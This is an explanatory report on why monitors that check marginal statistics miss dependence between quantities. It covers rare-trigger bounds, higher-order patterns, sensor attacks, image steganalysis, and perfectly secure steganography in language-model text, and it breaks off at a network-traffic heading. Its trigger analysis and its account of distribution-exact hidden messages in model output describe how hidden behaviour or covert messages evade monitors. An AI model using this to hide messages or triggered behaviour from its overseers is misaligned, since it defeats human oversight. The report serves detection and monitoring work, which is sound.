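# Why monitors that check marginal statistics miss behavior that only shows up conditionally

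## What a marginal check measures and what it leaves free

A monitor is any procedure that examines data and raises an alarm when the data depart from normal. Monitors look for hidden messages in image files, intrusions in network traffic, faulty or hijacked sensors in industrial plants, malicious examples in the data that train AI models, and harmful answers from those models. Most begin with simple summaries, such as how often each pixel value occurs in a file, how long the gaps between network packets last, or how often a model's answers contain flagged words. Each summary describes one quantity separately from the others. Statisticians call such a summary a marginal distribution, because row and column totals are traditionally written in the margins of a table.

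Such summaries are easy to compute and explain, and they catch a good deal. But an adversary can keep every one of them at its normal value and place the signal, or the harm, in how the quantities depend on one another. A few very small examples show how large this gap is and which kind of check closes it.

### Two columns, two data sets

Suppose 10,000 records have two columns, A and B, each holding yes or no. The columns are independent in the normal data but always agree in the altered data.

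| A | B | Normal data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| yes | no | 2,500 | 0 |
| no | yes | 2,500 | 0 |
| no | no | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Dividing the four counts by 10,000 gives the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Adding up the rows for each value of A gives the marginal distribution of A, which is half yes and half no in both data sets. The same holds for B. The conditional distribution of B given A is how often each value of B occurs among the records with a given value of A. Among the records where A is yes, B is yes half the time in the normal data and every time in the altered data.

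Real data fluctuate, so we can read the table as long-run shares, with each batch of 10,000 records drawn at random from one of the two distributions. A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of normal batches on which it raises the alarm, and its detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of altered batches on which it does. A monitor that raised the alarm at random would have equal rates.

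Suppose a monitor counts the yeses in column A and raises an alarm when the count is more than 98 away from 5,000. The count has a standard deviation of 50, so this happens on about 5% of normal batches. It also happens on about 5% of altered batches, because column A on its own is a series of fair coin tosses in both. Any rule that uses only column A has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, whatever the batch size, because its input has the same distribution in both cases. Such a rule is a marginal check, meaning a test that looks at each quantity, record or source separately.

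Testing both columns hardly helps. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever either test does, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, it can flag at most 10% of altered batches. This is because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, even when the events are dependent. With the counting rule above, the monitor flags altered batches less often than normal ones. It flags 9.75% of normal batches (1 − 0.95²) but only 5% of altered batches, because identical columns always trigger both tests or neither. The monitor can reach the 10% limit if one test looks for too many yeses in A and the other for too few in B. The two alarms then never coincide on altered data, so the monitor flags 10% of altered batches, a quarter of a percentage point above the normal rate.

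The same sum applies to larger sets of tests. Statisticians who test many columns usually divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests (the Bonferroni correction). For data with intact marginals, this also caps the detection rate of the whole set at the permitted false-alarm rate.

A joint check, also called a relational check, tests two or more quantities, records or sources together. The simplest one here counts the records in which A and B agree. Normal batches give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, while altered batches give 10,000, which is a hundred standard deviations away. Comparing the two yes-counts with each other is also a joint check, even though each count is a marginal statistic. The counts are always equal on altered batches, but on normal batches they are equal only about 0.6% of the time.

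Data can change in this way without any adversary. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests on twenty public data streams, grouped into five families, in which the relation between some features and a label changes at known points while the distribution of the features stays the same. Tests that compare one feature at a time missed every change in four of the families. They succeeded in the fifth because a fault in the program that generates the streams rescaled a column at the moment of change. Joint tests, which compare whole records, detected the changes in all five. However, a test that checked each feature and the label separately also detected the change in two of the other four families, which by the argument above is possible only if some column's own distribution had changed. That leaves two families as clean cases, in which column-by-column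 tests detected 0% of the changes and joint tests detected 100%.

The problem is worse with an adaptive adversary, who knows the check and chooses behavior to pass it. A joint distribution over ten yes/no columns has 1,023 free numbers, one for each of the 1,024 combinations, less one because the shares must add up to 100%. The ten marginals fix ten of them. The adversary can vary the other 1,013 without affecting any marginal check, as long as every share stays at zero or above.

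### When the condition is rare

In many applications one column records a behavior, such as a wrong answer, and the other records a condition that seldom holds. The condition under which a hidden behavior appears is its trigger. Write r for the overall rate of the behavior, p for the probability of the trigger and q for the rate of the behavior when the trigger is present. The overall rate is a weighted average:

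r = p × q + (1 − p) × (rate without the trigger)

The last term cannot be negative, so q is at most r/p, and because q is a probability, it is also at most 1. It equals r/p when the behavior never occurs outside the trigger. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate under the trigger can be at most 0.2% when the trigger is present in half of all cases, and at most 10% when it is present in 1% of cases. If the trigger is present in 0.1% of cases, the misbehavior can occur every time the trigger is present, and the overall rate is still 0.1%.

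By the same bound, holding the overall rate below 0.001%, or one case in 100,000, guarantees that the behavior stays below 1% under every trigger with a probability of 0.1% or more. A looser limit cannot guarantee this if the behavior may be confined to its trigger. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved the corresponding statement for prediction intervals, which are ranges constructed to contain the true value with a set frequency, say 95% of the time. Their example is a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The range can be right for 95% of patients on average and wrong for every patient under 25. The r/p bound allows this if the under-25s make up no more than 5% of the patients. If they make up 10%, up to half of them can receive a wrong range.

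An overall coverage rate of 99.5% guarantees at least 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. This is the r/p bound again, with a miss rate of 0.5% and a group of 10%. Raising the overall rate this far makes the ranges much wider. Barber and colleagues also showed that, without assumptions about the data, no method does essentially better than this tightening, although guarantees for a limited family of groups are possible. The book *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly explains that a method can guarantee coverage for one large group, but that some finer guarantees are impossible without further assumptions.

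An overall rate can meet its target while a subgroup falls short, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. The overall coverage of the forecast ranges matched its target throughout, but coverage for the high-risk subgroup fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, forecasting model and target level. With a target of 90%, the ranges covered 83% of the patients with more severe dementia on a standard clinical scale. Averaging over subgroups can also conceal a shortfall. Across the demographic groups the mean shortfall was zero, even though coverage fell about 5 points short for people aged 80 and over and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

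These shortfalls are far smaller than the r/p bound allows, as one would expect of shortfalls caused by chance and disease. The bound describes how large a shortfall an adversary could cause, and an adversary has good reason to choose a rare trigger.

### Pairs, triples and the order of a check

It would be convenient if checking all pairs of columns settled the matter. It does not. Toss two fair coins, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let a third bit be 1 if exactly one of the coins shows heads. The third bit is the exclusive-or of the first two. Only four combinations of the three bits ever occur:

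| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Any two of the three bit columns contain each of the four possible pairs exactly once. Every pair of bits is therefore independent, like two coin tosses, and a test on any pair raises the alarm as often on these data as on three unrelated coins. But any two bits determine the third, so only four of the eight possible combinations appear. Three unrelated coins would produce all eight, each with a share of 1/8.

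The order of a check is the number of quantities it examines together, so a marginal check has order one and a check on pairs has order two. The exclusive-or construction extends to every order k. It starts with k fair coin flips and adds one more bit, which is 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. Any k of these k + 1 bits are independent of each other, but together they determine the remaining bit. A check of order k + 1 can therefore distinguish these bits from independent fair coin flips, but no check of order k can.

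The argument about false alarms also applies to checks on groups of k columns. If two data sets agree on the joint distribution of every such group, each test on a group raises an alarm equally often on both. The chance that at least one of several tests raises an alarm is then at most the sum of their false-alarm rates. Increasing k by one does leave the adversary less freedom. In the example of ten yes/no columns, checking the 45 pairs fixes another 45 of the original 1,023 free numbers, and checking the 120 triples fixes another 120. After all checks up to order three, 848 remain free.

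The exclusive-or pattern has a well-known counterpart in audits of automated decisions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly and independently by race and by gender, and a classifier that gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender receive a positive decision, so an audit by race alone or by gender alone shows no disparity, even though the rate among black women is zero.

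An audit by race already counts as a joint check of order two, since it compares race with the decision. The decision in this example is an exclusive-or of race and gender (up to the choice of labels), so the pattern first appears at order three, when race, gender and the decision are checked together. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations on real data after applying ordinary machine-learning methods, with no intent to deceive. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making classifiers fair often satisfied the constraint on each attribute alone but violated it on combinations of attributes. Checking all combinations is computationally hard in the worst case.

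A sequence of sensor readings can also pass marginal checks while its joint distribution changes. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) studied a controller that forecasts each sensor reading and checks the forecast errors, which in normal operation behave like independent draws from a bell curve. They constructed an attack that leaves the distribution of every single error and every pair of errors exactly as it was, and changes only the distribution of runs of three consecutive errors. In their simulation, a check on the size of single errors and a check on all pairs both missed the attack, while a check on three errors at once detected it. They also proved that, in the long run, an attack escapes every statistical test of the readings if and only if it preserves the distribution of blocks of every length.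 A practical detector can check blocks only up to some length, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may miss attacks that show up only in longer blocks.

### Measuring the gap in bits

The examples so far are all-or-nothing. To compare milder cases, one needs a measure of how far altered data are from normal data, and of how much of that distance a marginal check can use. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an altered distribution P and a normal distribution Q it is

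D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all combinations x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit.

In the two-column example, each of the two surviving combinations has a share of 1/2 in the altered data and 1/4 in the normal data, so the divergence D is log₂ 2, or one bit per record. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when A and B agree in all n records. It always raises the alarm on altered data, and does so on normal data with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand after ten records. In general, for a fixed detection rate, the lowest false-alarm rate a monitor can reach with n independent records shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −nD. If D is zero, the monitor cannot distinguish altered data from normal data, however many records it collects.

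*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) considers an observer who has to decide whether a message is innocent or carries a secret part. It measures the security of the hiding scheme with the same quantity, the divergence between the distribution of innocent messages and the distribution of messages with a secret part.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginals, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The total correlation, C(P), extends this to three or more quantities as the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of its marginals. When the total correlation is zero, every conditional probability equals the corresponding marginal probability. *DIADA*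 (2026), a system for combining tables in large data collections, uses this fact to decide which columns belong together.

Suppose now that the columns are independent in the normal data, so that Q is the product of its marginals Q₁ to Q_k. Then the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

D(P‖Q) = [D(P₁‖Q₁) + … + D(P_k‖Q_k)] + C(P)

The proof starts by factoring the ratio of P to Q. For any combination of values, this ratio equals the ratio of P to the product of its own marginals, times the single-column ratios P₁/Q₁, P₂/Q₂ and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each term is then averaged over P. The average of the first term is the total correlation, by definition. Each of the other terms involves only one column, so its average depends only on that column's marginal and equals the marginal divergence. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*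 (Cook, 2025) proves the case in which all columns have the same normal distribution, and the same steps work when the distributions differ.

A marginal check responds only to the part in square brackets. An adversary who keeps every marginal at its normal value sets that part to zero and can still make the total correlation as large as the columns permit. With k fair yes/no columns, the maximum is k − 1 bits per record, which the adversary reaches by making all the columns identical.

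Intermediate cases are common. Cook computed one example, in which three balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with two balls of each of three colors. Each draw by itself has the same distribution as a draw from the full urn, so the marginal part of the divergence from independent draws is zero. The draws depend on each other slightly, because a color becomes rarer once it has come up, so the total divergence of 0.248 bits is all total correlation.

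The total correlation splits further by order. In the urn example, Cook attributes 0.189 bits to pairs and 0.059 bits to the triple. For the exclusive-or bits, the pairs contribute nothing and the triple contributes one full bit. The paper describes a negative third-order term as the mark of this kind of cooperation between variables, but its own formula gives plus one. These terms do not measure how much evidence is available at each order. Three copies of the same bit have a total correlation of two bits, which the formula divides into three bits for the pairs and minus one for the triple, yet a check on pairs is enough to find that dependence.

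### Dependence added and dependence lost

The identity holds only when the variables are independent in normal data. That fits one kind of adversary, who adds dependence where normal data have less or none. For example, a trigger ties a behavior to a condition that should be irrelevant, and a code ties the choice of one symbol to another symbol or to a message. In the two-column example, the alteration adds one bit of dependence per record.

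In many systems the normal data are strongly dependent, so an adversary who wants to look normal has to reproduce the dependence too. For example, two vibration sensors on the same machine rise and fall together. An adversary who takes over one of them can match that sensor's usual distribution perfectly and still lose the connection with the other. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) call this the marginal attack in *Feature Shift Detection*. They assume an adversary who controls some sensors and cannot observe the rest, and argue that the best such an adversary can do is to reproduce the distribution of the captured sensors independently of the others. They therefore test the conditional distribution of each sensor given all the others. They concede that if the adversary controls every sensor, nothing in the sensor data will reveal the attack.

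In a variation on the two-column example, A and B agree in 90% of the normal records, each column is still yes half the time, and the adversary replaces B with independent fair coin tosses. Both marginals stay the same. The total correlation of the altered data is zero, so a monitor that searches for suspicious dependence finds none. But the altered data diverges from the normal data by about 0.74 bits per record, and a monitor that compares agreement with the usual 90% needs only a few dozen records to detect the drop to 50%.

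Joint checks should do better against lost dependence than against added dependence of unknown form, at least while part of the system is outside the adversary's control. When dependence is lost, the defender can learn from past data which relations to expect, and the adversary has to reproduce all of them, which requires access to the other quantities. An adversary who adds dependence chooses the relation, and the defender has to search for it. Among 1,000 columns there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and the adversary needs only one of them.

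### What a behavior can depend on

Most of the dependencies so far have been between columns of the same record. These are the simplest for a defender to check because the values arrive together. Examples are the dependence between race, gender and decision in the audit, and a phrase in a question that changes the answer.

A behavior can also depend on earlier records. Each reading, packet or message is then ordinary by itself, and the signal is in their order or spacing. A monitor that discards each record after checking it cannot compute the statistic it needs, whatever its threshold. The attack on runs of three forecast errors is an example. It involves successive values from a single sensor, so the check has to keep at least three of them in memory.

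A marginal check can also miss how an observation relates to other sources, such as a second sensor, a second account, or the rest of a large sample. Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, built an extreme case for particle physics, where researchers search for a few unusual collisions ("signal") among many ordinary ones ("background"). In the simulation, 2% of 5,000 events are signal. All signal events in one run cluster around a common center, which changes at random from run to run so that a single signal event has exactly the same distribution as a background event. A classifier that uses only an event's own features therefore can't do better than guessing. The usual measure of performance is the probability that a randomly chosen signal event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background event, which is 0.5 for any such classifier. It was 0.80 for a score that compared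 each event with all the others, and 0.88 for a score that was given the hidden center.

Dorigo also ran a control in which every signal event has its own center. Each event looks the same as before on its own, but the events no longer share a center, and the score fell back to 0.50. Looking at many records together is useful only if they are related. When they are, more records help. With 20,000 events, the comparison recovered about 94% of the advantage over guessing that a similar score had when it was given the center.

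The last possibility is a secret key, a random sequence that the adversary has and the monitor lacks. In the exclusive-or table, let the first bit be an ordinary visible quantity, the second the key, and the third the behavior. Someone with the key can work out the behavior from the visible quantity, or the reverse, without error. Someone without it sees only the other two columns, which are independent of each other. If each key bit is truly random and used only once, checking higher-order statistics does not help either, because no set of columns the monitor can check includes the key.

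## Steganography: hiding a message while keeping the histogram

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking data so that an observer does not notice that it exists. Encryption hides only the content, so an observer can still see that two people are exchanging something secret. The carrier can be a photograph, a sound file, a text or even the timing of network packets. Researchers call the original file the cover and the file with the message in it the stego file. Steganalysis is the attempt to tell stego files from covers.

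The sender normally encrypts the message before hiding it, using a key that the recipient also has, so the hidden bits look like fair coin tosses and the observer cannot recognize them. But the bits they replace were seldom that random and usually depended on the data around them. Steganalysis looks for the statistical changes that the replacement causes. With JPEG images, the designers of hiding programs learned to restore the marginal distribution, and the designers of detectors then began checking joint distributions.

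### The histogram and the chi-square test

JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block by 64 whole numbers, called coefficients, which give the strengths of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The last binary digit of a coefficient, its least significant bit, determines whether the coefficient is even or odd. Changing these bits has little visible effect, and early steganography programs overwrote them with the message.

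Overwriting a coefficient's last bit can turn a 2 into a 3 or a 3 into a 2, but never a 3 into a 4, so coefficients move only within fixed pairs of values. Since an encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, the two counts in each pair move closer together. If an image has 1,000 twos and 600 threes and all of them carry message bits, it ends up with about 800 of each. If half of them do, it ends up with about 900 twos and 700 threes. *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis* (Provos, 2001) shows that, in general, using a fraction α of the coefficients multiplies the difference between the two counts by 1 − α.

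Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann built a test on this effect. For each pair of values, the test takes the average of the two counts as the expected count and computes

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the sum runs over all pairs and "observed" is the count of the even value. In the example, the pair contributes 50 to the sum in the untouched image (200²/800), about 13 when half of the coefficients carry message bits, and about 0.5 when all of them do. The test then converts the sum into the probability that pairs with truly equal counts would produce a sum at least this large. In most uses of a chi-square test a poor fit is the suspicious result. Here it is a good fit, because the paired counts in natural images are uneven.

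This test is a marginal check because it uses only how often each value occurs. The original version takes larger and larger samples from the start of the image, so it catches messages that fill the image from the start but misses messages spread thinly over the whole image. Provos extended the test with a window that covers 3.2% of the coefficients and moves across the image in steps of 1%. On an example image, the extended test detected a spread-out message in several places and found nothing in the unmodified image.

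### OutGuess and the borders between blocks

Provos also wrote OutGuess, a program that hides a message and then makes compensating changes elsewhere in the image until every coefficient value is about as frequent as before. A test that uses only frequency counts then has almost nothing to detect.

How easily a hidden message can be detected depends heavily on which statistics the hider preserves. An earlier attempt by Provos kept the overall share of odd coefficients and the unpredictability of the last bits, but ignored the counts of individual values. It pushed the numbers of twos and threes even closer together, and the extended chi-square test detected it more easily than a message hidden without any compensation.

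Provos tried the final version on 54 photographs, each with a hidden message of about 14,700 bits and on average about 46,000 usable coefficients. Embedding lowered the share of odd coefficients from 63.4% to 59.1% without compensation, but only to 62.9% with it. Compensation took about 3,000 extra changes per image, a fifth of the length of the message. It also limits the message size, because the rarer value in each pair must leave enough coefficients unused. For a pair with counts of 1,000 and 600, at most 75% of the coefficients can carry message bits. In images with enough room, only about five differences remained uncorrected on average. The extended chi-square test no longer detected the hidden messages, though Provos showed this on example images and did not give detection and false-alarm rates for the whole set.

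Provos presented the program at a conference in mid-August 2001. According to a note dated August 31 on the OutGuess website, higher-level statistical tests can detect it. According to a second note, from September 2002, it is reliably detected by an attack that Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and Dorin Hogea published as *Attacking the OutGuess*.

JPEG compresses each block of an image separately, which leaves faint jumps in brightness where two blocks meet. Their test measures these jumps by adding up the absolute differences between the pixels on either side of every border. Hiding a message changes the coefficients in each block independently of neighboring blocks, so the jumps grow. The compensating changes make them grow further for the same reason. Two images can have identical histograms and very different border sums, because the sum depends on how the coefficients are arranged.

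The border sum alone is weak evidence of a hidden message, since a picture of gravel has larger jumps than a picture of the sky. Fridrich and colleagues therefore estimated the normal value from the suspect image. They decompressed it, trimmed it by a few pixels so that the old block borders fell inside the new blocks, and compressed it again. The trimmed copy has statistics close to those of the lost original. They also inserted a test message and measured how much the border sum rose. It rises less in an image that already contains a message, and the shortfall gives an estimate of that message's length.

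Fridrich later combined 23 statistics of JPEG coefficients into a general detector. Some are co-occurrence counts, which record how often each pair of values occurs at the same position in two neighboring blocks. Even one such count is enough to detect OutGuess very reliably when the image holds as much hidden data as it can. Neighboring blocks of a photograph normally resemble each other, and hiding the message weakens that dependence.

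### Differences between neighboring pixels

Hiders can avoid the drift within pairs of values by using LSB matching, which works on pixel values instead of JPEG coefficients and randomly raises or lowers each changed pixel by one. Even values can then also move down and odd values up, so the drift that the chi-square test measures is absent. The changes still add a small amount of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

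Real cameras do not produce noise of that kind. Raw sensor noise is largely independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then interpolates colors, removes noise and sharpens, and each of these steps mixes neighboring pixels. In *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) built a detector that models the normal dependence between neighbors and detects deviations from it.

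The researchers work with the difference between each pixel and the next, which can take only 511 values. Counting how often each combination of neighboring values occurs would be more direct, but 256 shades of gray give 65,536 possible pairs and almost 17 million triples, far too many to estimate from one image. They found that the distribution of the difference hardly depends on how bright the pixels are, so little information is lost. Subtracting neighbors also removes most of the picture content and leaves the noise, where the message is.

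They then model the sequence of differences as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next value depend only on the last one or few values. The detector's features are transition frequencies, such as how often a difference of 1 follows two differences of 0. Hidden messages disturb these frequencies because each pixel is part of two differences, so raising a pixel by one raises the difference on one side and lowers the difference on the other.

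The best version conditions each difference on the previous two and ignores differences larger than 3 in either direction. Each difference then has seven possible values, which gives 7³ = 343 transition frequencies. The detector computes one set for rows and columns and another for diagonals, for a total of 686 features. Three successive differences involve four consecutive pixels, so this report calls it a check of order four.

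A simpler version conditions each difference only on the previous one, so it looks at three pixels. It has 162 features with differences up to 4 and 578 with differences up to 8. The larger set was less accurate, probably because big differences are rare and add mostly noise. Going from three pixels to four improved accuracy considerably, so the useful extra information came from conditioning on another difference rather than from covering a wider range of differences.

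Pevný and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to separate covers from stego images. They tested it on four image collections with messages of 0.25 and 0.5 bits per pixel. They measured error as the average of the false-alarm rate and the missed-message rate at the best threshold, so guessing scores 50%. The next-best detector made about three times as many errors.

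Accuracy depends heavily on knowing what normal images look like. Messages were harder to detect in scanned film, which is noisy, than in smooth JPEG-compressed photographs. When the researchers trained the detector on three of the collections and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy dropped significantly. Training on a mixture of all four recovered most of the loss, leaving the error about 4 percentage points higher than that of detectors specialized for one collection. An observer who monitors images from the internet is usually closer to the case where the detector is tested on an unfamiliar collection.

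The same features also detected messages hidden in JPEG coefficients, although nobody had designed them for that. The clearest example is YASS, a hiding method designed to defeat detectors that reconstruct the original statistics from a cropped copy of the image. YASS compresses the image repeatedly, which distorts relations between pixels that its designers had not protected. As a result, the pixel differences detected it better than the leading JPEG features did.

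### What it costs to match higher orders

A hider can respond by also preserving the statistics of pairs, triples and larger groups of pixels. In *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis*, Powell measured how much room this leaves for a message. The study uses the older method of overwriting last bits, here in pixels. Researchers have developed a family of tests of increasing order for this method.

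The test on pairs uses a symmetry of natural photographs. Neighboring values such as (100, 101), where the first is even, are about as common as neighbors such as (101, 102), where the first is odd. Overwriting last bits disturbs this balance. Equal neighbors such as (100, 100) are very common, and overwriting turns some of them into pairs like (100, 101), which become more common as a result. New pairs like (101, 102) can come only from pairs such as (100, 102) or (101, 103), which are further apart and therefore rarer, so fewer are created than destroyed. The size of the imbalance gives an estimate of the message length. Tests on pairs can detect messages that occupy as little as 3% to 5% of the pixels. The corresponding test on triples detects messages down to about 4%, gives fewer false alarms on uncompressed images, and works much better on images that were once JPEG-compressed.

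Preserving pair statistics alone does not keep a message hidden. In 1,000 grayscale photographs with intact pair statistics, the test on triples detected a message in almost every image and estimated its length to within 50% in most. Powell then looked for the longest message that neither test would detect, and estimated the capacity at higher orders. The table gives average capacity as the share of stored values (one per pixel in grayscale, three in color) that can each carry one bit.

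| Statistics kept normal | Average capacity |
|---|---|
| Pairs | around 50% |
| Pairs and triples | 12% in grayscale, 17% in color, 21% in JPEG-compressed color images |
| Groups of up to four pixels | around 4% |
| Groups of up to five pixels | under 1% |

The figure for pairs comes from earlier work that Powell cites, and the 21% corresponds to 0.21 bits per color channel. Capacity falls quickly because larger groups come in many more types, and a photograph has few examples of each. The hider needs spare examples of a type to keep its count constant, and if one type has no spares, that blocks a whole family of related groups. Powell also tried to preserve groups of six pixels in full, which would also have preserved pairs and triples. Half of the color images and a fifth of the grayscale images could then carry no hidden data, and the capacity of the rest was 0.02% for color and 0.01%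 for grayscale.

The table applies to only one way of hiding messages and doesn't set a limit for images in general. It also covers resistance to only two tests. Powell's method leaves traces in the histogram, although the chi-square test is weak for short messages spread over the image. Some detectors that work on other principles still succeed. A test on groups of four pixels could in principle find these messages too. In practice, it produces several candidate answers, and choosing between them requires the tests on pairs and triples, which now indicate that there is no message.

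### Perfect security and the square-root law

All of this concerns particular tests. Cachin's definition covers every possible test at once. It calls a scheme ε-secure if

D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε

where P_C is the distribution of covers and P_S the distribution of stego files, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. The number ε limits what any observer can achieve. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm and misses a share β of the stego files. Its verdict is then always "innocent" for covers and "innocent" with probability β for stego files, so the divergence between the verdicts is log₂(1/β). Computing a verdict from a file cannot increase the divergence, so log₂(1/β) is at most ε, and β is at least 2^(−ε). With ε at 0.1 bits, such a monitor detects at most 7% of the stego files.

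In imperfect schemes, the safe message length grows more slowly than the cover. If a hider changes a small fraction γ of a cover's n elements, the distribution shifts by an amount proportional to γ. The divergence between the original and altered distributions is zero at γ = 0 and cannot be negative, so it grows with the square of γ. It is about cγ² per element, where c depends on the scheme, and about cnγ² in total. Keeping the total below ε requires γ to be at most √(ε/cn), which allows √(εn/c) changes. This is the square-root law of steganography, which Tomáš Filler, Andrew Ker and Jessica Fridrich proved in 2009 for covers that behave like a Markov chain. If 10,000 changes are just safe in an image of one million pixels, only 20,000 are safe in an image of four million. A hider who changes a constant fraction of ever larger covers is eventually certain to be detected.

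The law also explains an objection that Wang and Moulin raise in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* to a looser definition Cachin proposed for long sequences. That definition counts a scheme as perfectly secure if the divergence per element tends to zero, but the total divergence can still grow without limit. For example, if the number of changes grows like n^0.6, the divergence per element shrinks like n^(−0.8), while the total grows like n^0.2. The observer's errors can then disappear as the sequence gets longer, so Wang and Moulin call the term "perfectly secure" misleading here.

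A coupling of two distributions is any joint distribution that has the two as its marginals. Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a scheme is perfectly secure under the strict definition exactly when it corresponds to a coupling between the encrypted messages and the covers. Every scheme produces a joint distribution of messages and stego files, in which the messages are uniformly distributed because they are encrypted. The scheme is perfectly secure if the stego files have the same distribution as the covers, which makes the joint distribution a coupling. Conversely, the sender can work out from any coupling how often to use each file for a given message.

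In the two small data sets from the previous section, let column A be the message bit and column B the file that the observer sees. Both tables are couplings of the same two marginals. In the normal table the file is independent of the message and transmits nothing, while in the altered table it transmits one full bit. The observer has only column B, which is the same in both. The mutual information between message and file measures how much gets through, and it can never exceed the entropy (the average unpredictability, in bits) of the files. If one of two files normally occurs three times out of four, the best coupling transmits about 0.31 bits. No test on the files can detect messages sent with a perfect scheme, though an observer can still try to destroy them, for instance by recompressing every image.

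### When the marginal is enough

Perfect security requires only keeping the histogram when the elements of a cover are independent draws from the same distribution, like a series of coin tosses. If 10,000 tosses include 5,020 heads, every arrangement of those heads is equally likely, so the order contains no further information. A stego file with exactly the histogram of its cover, and its elements in a random order, therefore has exactly the distribution of a cover.

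The order must be random, because a scheme that sorted the values from small to large would preserve the histogram perfectly, yet anyone could spot it. Wang and Moulin proved that, for covers with independent elements, any code that preserves each cover's histogram becomes perfectly secure if a secret key makes all orders equally likely. In the decomposition from the previous section, the matching histogram removes the marginal part of the divergence and the random order removes the total correlation. Wang and Moulin also showed that, for such covers, the maximum message length is the same whether the hider has to match only the marginal distribution or the entire joint distribution.

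Photographs are far from this ideal, as the sharp fall in Powell's capacities shows. When each value in a cover depends on the one before it, the table of transition counts takes the histogram's role. *Steganalysis of Spread Spectrum Data Hiding Exploiting Cover Memory* measures detectability by the distance between two such tables. Pevný and colleagues also use transition frequencies as features. But nobody knows the full joint distribution of natural photographs, so neither the hider nor the detector can be sure which relations the other will consider.

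### Text from language models

For text from a language model, the joint distribution is available. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. If a hiding scheme selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it, every whole text is as probable as it would be in the model's ordinary output. The frequencies of words, pairs of words and sentences therefore match too. The divergence is zero, so higher-order checks can't detect the hidden message any better than a word count can.

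This avoids the large loss of message capacity that comes with preserving higher-order statistics in images, but capacity is still limited. When the model is almost certain of the next token, that token can carry almost no information.

The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so an error of 0.001 bits per token amounts to one bit after 1,000 tokens. By the bound above, a monitor with no false alarms could then detect up to half of such texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu et al., 2026) compares six methods with formal security arguments. Four of them keep the model's distribution exactly at every step, and two from 2021 do not. Exact methods have also come to need less computation. In iMEC, a 2023 method based on couplings, the computation per token grows exponentially with the size of the message block, while in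 some other exact methods it grows only in proportion to the number of candidate tokens.

The guarantee has practical weak points. The recipient sees text, not tokens, and splitting that text again can produce different tokens from the sender's, for example one token where the sender used two. The rest of the message then becomes unreadable. Yan and colleagues list six remedies. Three rule out these errors but change the distribution, which makes detection possible, while two keep the distribution but cannot exclude every error. Only SyncPool achieves both, and it needs more computation than the fastest alternatives. The same model can also compute slightly different probabilities on different hardware, so the sender and recipient may not have the same numbers for encoding and decoding.

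A more basic weakness is the assumption that the model is the normal source of text. Zero divergence from a model's output gives little protection on a forum where people write their own posts, because a detector of machine-written text will flag the stego texts along with any other machine-written text. The prompt and sampling settings must also be normal. A typical restaurant review is conspicuous if it comes from an account that has only ever discussed tax law, and the distribution covered by the proof doesn't include this relation between a text and its sender.

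The assumption also affects how to interpret published detection results. According to Yan and colleagues, film reviews, Twitter posts and news articles are now the standard evaluation data. If the innocent examples are human texts like these, a detector can score well just by recognizing machine-written text, without detecting any hidden message. A fair test of an exact scheme would compare its output with ordinary output from the same model under the same prompt. In theory, no detector will do better than guessing on that test.

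Whether an inexact scheme escapes detection depends largely on the strength of the detector, and researchers usually test against old ones. The survey lists 60 detection methods, but the five used most often to evaluate new hiding schemes are neural networks from 2019 and 2020. Only five of the listed methods can use large language models, an approach that Yan and colleagues describe as still relatively unexplored. Three of these are from 2025 and 2026, and they combine text generation with classification, use knowledge graphs, or extract many kinds of features at once. A scheme that changes the model's probabilities slightly and passes the older tests may therefore still be detectable.

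## Network traffic: the right delays in the wrong order

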